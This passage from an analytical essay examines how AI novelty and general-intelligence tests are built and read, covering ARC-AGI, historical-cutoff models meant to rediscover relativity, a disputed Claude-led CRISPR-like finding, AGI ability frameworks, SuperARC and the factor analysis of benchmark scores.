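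Selection probably explains part of why models seem able to invent in mathematics but not in machine learning. OpenAI could post the one success in eleven and leave out the rest, while Epoch AI tried one task and reported what happened. A proof is also quick to check and does not depend on noisy experiments, so a model can discard many bad proofs in the time it takes to find out that one training method doesn't work.

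### Claude's CRISPR-like finding

In September 2026 Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In early October nobody knew what the new system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

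The team's results could have reached the agents if Anthropic had trained Claude on the conversation or if its biologists had read it. The New York Times reported that the company denied both, saying that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, which the denial does not cover. The results may also never have leaked, since two groups that search the same kind of data for systems like CRISPR may well find the same one.

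A full record of the instructions given to the agents would show how much people had guided them, but not what the weights already contained. Outsiders can search published papers for an earlier version of a finding, but here the earlier version was unpublished and came to light only because its owners happened to speak up. Results that "nobody has published" may still exist in drafts, grant proposals and chats, and in biology, unlike in mathematics, several teams often reach the same result within a few months of each other.

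### Solving a problem and choosing one

Even a proof that draws on no earlier solution depends on someone having posed the problem. A person had stated each of the 4,000 problems precisely enough for a model to start work. Faisal reports that the organisers of ARC Prize made a similar point, saying that frontier AI has shown it can exhaustively work through open problems once they are formalised. One of their examples was the proof that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859.

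*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) builds a general argument on this difference. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain something. Given Einstein's assumptions, a language model could plausibly derive the theorems of general relativity. But deduction can't supply those assumptions, because it starts from them, and there was too little experimental data at the time to infer them by induction. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump to such assumptions and proposes training them on simulated physical worlds to give them the experience that Einstein drew on.

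The distinction is useful, but the impossibility claim goes too far. The position paper relies on one historical case and does not test a model. Einstein arrived at his assumptions by imagining physical experience, but that doesn't establish that there is no other way to arrive at them. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument that is easier to test. On this view, corrections can absorb small discrepancies in a theory, and a real jump begins only when the theory's existing rules are no longer tenable, as when Max Planck assumed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. On a tiny scale, some models in *Numberwang* also patched a failing guess with special cases instead of replacing it, but they were models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

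Machine learning has milder examples of the gap. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One of the deepest contributions was Muon, a training algorithm that people invented in 2024, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI systems have contributed to some recent records. In a different contest, a method using AI produced a piece of graphics-processor code for the protein model AlphaFold that ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set that task called the method's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

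### A model that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test whose answer nobody could have leaked. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (Huxiu, 2026) discusses another version, with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory, as the target.

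The choice of year changes what the model has to discover. Einstein published the starting idea of general relativity, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on all the physics of 1911 would therefore have read that idea already and would need to complete the theory, which took Einstein four more years and some difficult mathematics. The 1901 version comes closer to testing whether a model can produce such an idea itself, though Hendrik Lorentz had already published some of the relevant equations by then.

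*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why disguising the physics, though easier than retraining a model, is not enough. An open model with 20 billion weights read pairs of explanations from the history of science, such as Einstein's reading of certain equations and Lorentz's earlier one, and had to pick the reinterpretation. A guess would be right half the time. In the disguised version, every name was replaced. Two of the five episodes were invented as controls.

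| Episode | Named, % | Disguised, % |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67 | 42 |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100 | 50 |
| Two invented controls | 83 | 25 |
| All 60 trials | 87 | 48 |

Performance on relativity held up under the disguise because the expression (1 − *v*²)<sup>−1/2</sup> is recognisable whatever the letters are called. Failed recall could explain the drop on the other episodes, but not on the invented controls, where the drop was largest and there was no history to recall. Removing the names evidently takes away meaning as well as memory, much as disguising the block puzzles did.

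Several groups have begun to train models only on old text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a project called Machina Mirabilis that has attempted the 1911 test. *GPT-1905* has 3.3 billion weights and learned from about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers printed before 1905. Its training covered Lorentz's electron theory and Planck's early work but not special relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights trained on text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for Hassabis's purpose because the text discusses relativity at length.

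These models are weak by current standards. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which does about as well on a set of school science questions as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Even the largest models of this kind recall only a modest share of events from before their cutoff. If such a model fails to discover relativity, the most likely reason is that it is bad at physics, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train one that is good at it.

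Later knowledge can also enter a model through scanned books that have modern prefaces or wrong dates, so the TypewriterLM paper tests for leaks by asking about events after the cutoff. Post-training can introduce later knowledge too. According to the same paper, the developers of GPT-1900, a sister model to GPT-1905, taught it to follow instructions with answers that modern language models had written freely. TypewriterLM's own training restricts the answers to wording from historical sources.

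The examiner is a third source of leaks, and is harder to remove. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving the model observations from before relativity "plus consistency constraints". But an examiner who knows relativity will choose the constraints that turned out to matter, and deciding which facts to take seriously was part of what Einstein did. The paper also suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws, similar to the zorples that eggsyntax and ncase had planned. These worlds have a known answer and avoid the problem of old text because they have no history to leak, but their designer still decides what kind of law there is to find.

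### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release a new version of its test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a solver to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

A computer could score the earlier ARC tests, but invention will be harder to score that way. If a task has a single correct answer that its designer already knows, the solver is rediscovering the designer's idea, as in *Numberwang*. If it has no such answer, ARC Prize will need another measure of success that a computer can apply thousands of times, and developers can train models against such a measure.

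## 2025 and 2026: what does passing a novelty test show?

ARC-AGI-4 will be the fourth version of the test in about eight years, because the leading models have come close to the maximum on the first three. Anyone who concludes from those passes that the models have general intelligence relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The model scored near the maximum on a test of new problems.
2. It did not get there by remembering the answers or by practising on close copies of the problems.
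3. A solver that succeeds without such help must have the ability the test is meant to measure, such as learning new rules from little experience.
4. A solver with that ability can use it across the whole range of things that people can learn.

Few people dispute premise 1 for the ARC tests, although GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on what it could keep in memory. People who doubt premise 2 cite contamination and lookalike puzzles. Premises 3 and 4 are more widely disputed. Researchers who doubt that a test made for people works on machines reject premise 3. ARC Prize rejects premise 4 because it thinks each test covers only part of general intelligence. People who complain about moving goalposts accept all four premises, but usually claim only that each pass makes general intelligence more likely.

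### A test of what is still missing

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model falls short of this definition if there is one skill that people learn easily and it cannot, but passing any number of tests does not prove that it can learn everything else. The organisers therefore describe their tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. They said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, and again after Astra's result, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

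The test's history supports this caution. After a preview of o3 passed ARC-AGI-1, the released version failed nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, although ordinary people could solve the puzzles in both tests.

Test designers look for tasks that current models fail, so a low score at launch shows that a gap exists but is weak evidence of its size. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose from below 1% in May 2026 to near the maximum in September.

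### Moving the goalposts

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Definition of AGI* that the term AGI acts as "a constantly moving goalpost". Šprogar (2025) gives the standard example in *AGITB*. Many people had thought of chess as a test of real intelligence, but when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, they soon attributed the win to brute-force computation. Šprogar warns that if this happens every time, we may fail to recognise AGI when someone has built it.

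The best case for this view is that if failing a test counts against general intelligence, passing it has to count in favour, at least a little. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent model would pass a given test 95% of the time and a narrower one 50% of the time. One pass should then raise our estimate to 32%, and three independent passes should raise it to 63%.

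The size of the effect depends on how easily a narrower model could pass. If developers can prepare for each test once they know its format, a narrower model might pass 90% of the time, and three passes would raise the 20% only to 23%. The passes also have to be independent, and those on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 may not be, because the two tests share a format. The arguments about lookalike puzzles matter here because a pass is weaker evidence if a model without general intelligence could have done as well, even if no model cheated.

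ARC Prize can also reply that it has changed its tests but not its goal, since its definition of AGI is still close to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence. I find this mostly persuasive for ARC, but if no finite set of tests can show that a system meets a definition, people need to agree on when to count it as met. One option is the point at which designers can no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. They had not reached that point in November 2026, when the leading models still made mistakes on simple pictures in Humanity's First Exam.

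Šprogar's own test shows how hard it is to set a fixed goal. A system with no prior training must predict streams of binary signals and meet all thirteen of the test's requirements. Šprogar says that a good AGI test should be beyond current machine learning, so the target moves as machine learning improves. He says that humans pass, but concedes that nobody can check this directly, because several requirements involve comparing the internal states of two brains.

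### Valid for people, valid for machines

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence that leads psychologists to trust human intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and their general scores help predict how they will do at school and at work. When researchers build two sets of tests independently, the general scores from the two sets correlate at more than 0.95. This evidence comes from people, so it does not automatically apply to a machine that takes the same test.

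In one item from *A Definition of AGI*, the solver has to put the words "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" into alphabetical order. A person who has heard the list must remember it while sorting it, so the task measures their working memory. A language model has the list in its prompt and can refer back to it at every step. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such items measure the same property in machines as in people, and whether machines and people take them under comparable conditions.

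Chollet's objection to chess as a test for machines also applies to his own puzzles. We know that people who solve the puzzles can learn many other things, but this may not be true of machines.

If a pass may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person, a failure may not either, so the objection also weakens the case against machines. For example, a model that fails a picture puzzle may only have misread the picture. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Amelia Hardy compares AGI tests with IQ tests, which critics have long called imperfect and biased. Psychologists kept using IQ tests despite this criticism and collected evidence about what the scores predict. AI researchers could do the same for AGI tests.

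### Ten abilities in place of one score

One response to the dispute over premise 4 is to test many abilities separately. Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

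| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule in a card-sorting game | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
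| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Novelty tests such as ARC fall under on-the-spot reasoning, so a perfect result on all of them would add at most 10 points. This limit quantifies premise 4. GPT-5 scored seven points more than GPT-4 for on-the-spot reasoning, but no more for storing new memories.

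Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", where a model's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For instance, a long prompt can stand in for long-term memory until a job lasts for weeks and its history no longer fits. On this view, the memory features that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 are partly a workaround, though they work for at least the length of a game.

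The main criticism is that adding up the points lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that penalises uneven profiles, which lowers GPT-5 from 58%, a point above the published total, to 24%. The result depends heavily on the penalty chosen. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, would reduce GPT-5's total to zero because of its single zero.

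Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated this criticism. They point out that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. Their response addresses the criticism of the profile but not of the 57% total, which is the number most people will remember.

The individual scores are open to question too. GPT-5 got no credit for card sorting, worth one point of the hundred, yet models of its generation matched people in the NeuroCognition tests when the cards were described in words. The cards and model settings may have differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but they show how much a point can depend on the version of the task. Some of the example questions also come from published school exams. To guard against contamination, Hendrycks and colleagues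 advise testers to reword the questions or use similar ones. Because they specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, testers can replace a leaked question, but two testers may get different totals for the same model.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a similar proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and cognitive flexibility). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

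The framework covers human baselines more thoroughly than *A Definition of AGI* does. Testers would give each system a wide range of secret tasks for every faculty, and an independent group would check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would then do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of those people it outperforms. There is no overall score, so the results for a system in the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning would show both figures.

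This would avoid the ambiguity in the claim that "humans score 100%" on ARC-AGI-3, but it sets a demanding standard. Burnell and colleagues describe a system below the human median on even one faculty as having significant weaknesses, and by that rule most people have significant weaknesses too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the share would be larger, but it could not exceed half.

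Burnell and colleagues give profiles only for three hypothetical systems. They say several faculties still lack good tests, including learning, the main faculty that novelty tests try to measure. They expect creativity to be hard to measure because people disagree about whether something entirely new is good.

They also want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and nobody uses the bare model. A model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as they admit, as though a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. They say that some human categories may not suit machines, and that machines may have abilities with no human counterpart. Their framework avoids part of this objection because it concerns what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. The problem of prediction remains, because a percentile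 among people is informative only if it helps predict the machine's performance on other tasks.

### SuperARC: a test without human answers

*SuperARC* (2026), by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, takes another way around the problem by leaving people out and basing its test on the mathematics of compression. A short program that reproduces a sequence has captured its pattern and can be run further to predict what comes next. Given 010101010101, a model could copy the sequence, list the positions of the ones (2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12), or give a rule such as "repeat 01 six times". Of these answers, only the rule can be extended to predict the thirteenth digit.

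The score is

*d*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>/10 + *d*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub>/100,

where *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub> are the shares of sequences that the model reproduces with a rule, a list of positions and a copy. Each *d* measures how much those answers compress the sequences, from 0 to 1. The table shows some results on 100 binary sequences.

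| Solver | Rule, % | Positions, % | Copy, % | Wrong, % | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 80 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have got worse at abstraction while improving on tests designed around people. I doubt the table shows this. GPT-4o mini got every sequence right by copying it, and it is hard to believe that GPT-5.2 couldn't have done the same. GPT-5.2 may have scored lower because it tried to find rules and got them wrong, or because the way the testers asked for and read the answers suited older models.

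The comparison with the paper's own method is also circular, because that method scores 1.000 by design and supplies the complexity estimate used in the scoring. Part of the method runs a very large number of tiny programs and records their output. The paper accepts that some such methods resemble a giant lookup table, but says that its own goes further by joining the programs for short pieces into an explanation of a longer sequence. In Chollet's terms, a store of ready-made programs is still a prior, much like the 142 functions used by the winning entry in the 2020 ARC contest.

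Complexity estimates are also less reliable for short sequences, because the shortest program that produces one depends heavily on the programming language. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge this lower reliability and adjust for length.

Models did considerably better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The paper attributes this to memorisation and recommends using only binary sequences. That is sensible if the aim is to rule out memory, but it also removes the items on which models had shown some success. The paper says that people are unlikely to do well on the test either, and that a system could excel at it with no common sense or social intelligence. SuperARC therefore measures something precisely defined, but it leaves premise 4 as uncertain as before.

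### Do scores rise together?

Models that do well on one test generally do well on others, which makes premise 4 easier to defend. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both.

Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to look for a few underlying scores that could account for such correlations. In human tests, a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people. For AI models the figure is often higher. Krakauer found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks, and Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% with 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a broader collection, so the figure depends on which benchmarks are included.

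Epoch AI uses this regularity to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, even if they never took the same tests. The underlying method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Roughly, it gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and predicts a score of

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

On an index that puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that such an index measures a propensity to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same. The size of a step on the scale also depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind the index, so a ten-point rise may not represent the same amount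 of progress at the top as at the bottom.

### One ability, or more of everything?

A common factor can arise without a single underlying ability. Suppose mathematics, programming and vision were entirely separate skills, and a company had to pay to improve each one. If it spent one unit on each in 2023, two in 2024 and three in 2025, all three scores would rise together. A factor analysis of its models' scores would find a single strong factor that reflected the company's spending.

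Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, and contrasts it with a "deep" one in which a single ability improves everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second component, on which models score highly if they are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the effort apparently did not carry over to everything else. The component was only borderline significant, so Epoch AI gives it little weight.

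Researchers have tried to remove the effects of time and model size from benchmark results. When Krakauer subtracted the upward trend over time from each benchmark, the leading component still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Zhu made the same kind of adjustment in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), and the leading factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with only 96 model settings the true drop could have been zero. Zhu also describes a thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

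A common factor therefore remains across the benchmarks after these corrections, but it could still reflect developers' effort. Two models released in the same month may differ in how much their developers spent on data for all skills, and neither release date nor number of weights measures that difference. Models also learn from much the same internet text. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical factor, which he thinks AI models clearly have, from a single mental capacity that causes it. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether such a capacity explains the factor in people.

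These analyses have a more basic limit as evidence about premise 4, because they describe differences between models, not the range of what any one model can do. If every model were excellent at mathematics and hopeless at remembering yesterday's conversation, neither skill would vary, so a factor analysis would miss both facts. A strong general factor can exist alongside a large gap that all the models share, which is the kind of gap ARC Prize looks for.

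### Predicting performance at work

The usual way to judge a test is to see what it predicts, but AI researchers do this less than one might hope. Zhu notes that only 53% of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

Zhu tried to predict scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service, from the other benchmarks on the same leaderboard. A model's release date and size alone accounted for 46% of the variation. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77%, and a version with three factors accounted for 81%. The three-factor version lost its advantage under a different family of prediction methods, but the plain average did well throughout the main analysis.

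By this standard, an ARC score would have to improve on a prediction of performance at work made from the average of ordinary benchmarks. Correlation with performance at work isn't enough, since nearly every benchmark has that. On these four tests, the average leaves only about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Zhu's set covers academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions, but doesn't include ARC's puzzles or games, so it doesn't test whether they improve the prediction. Zhu also doesn't establish whether the four work benchmarks predict performance in an actual job.

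The organisation METR measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the combined index fitted METR's results better than a typical single benchmark did. A few single benchmarks fitted them better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so this was probably chance.

Novelty tests might still have an advantage for jobs that change or that nobody has done before, where practice on familiar tasks helps least. One could check this by giving unfamiliar work, under the same conditions, to models with similar average scores but different scores on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small look like a promising pair because their scores are close on the grid puzzles and far apart on the games, though a tester would first have to rule out a difference in harness.
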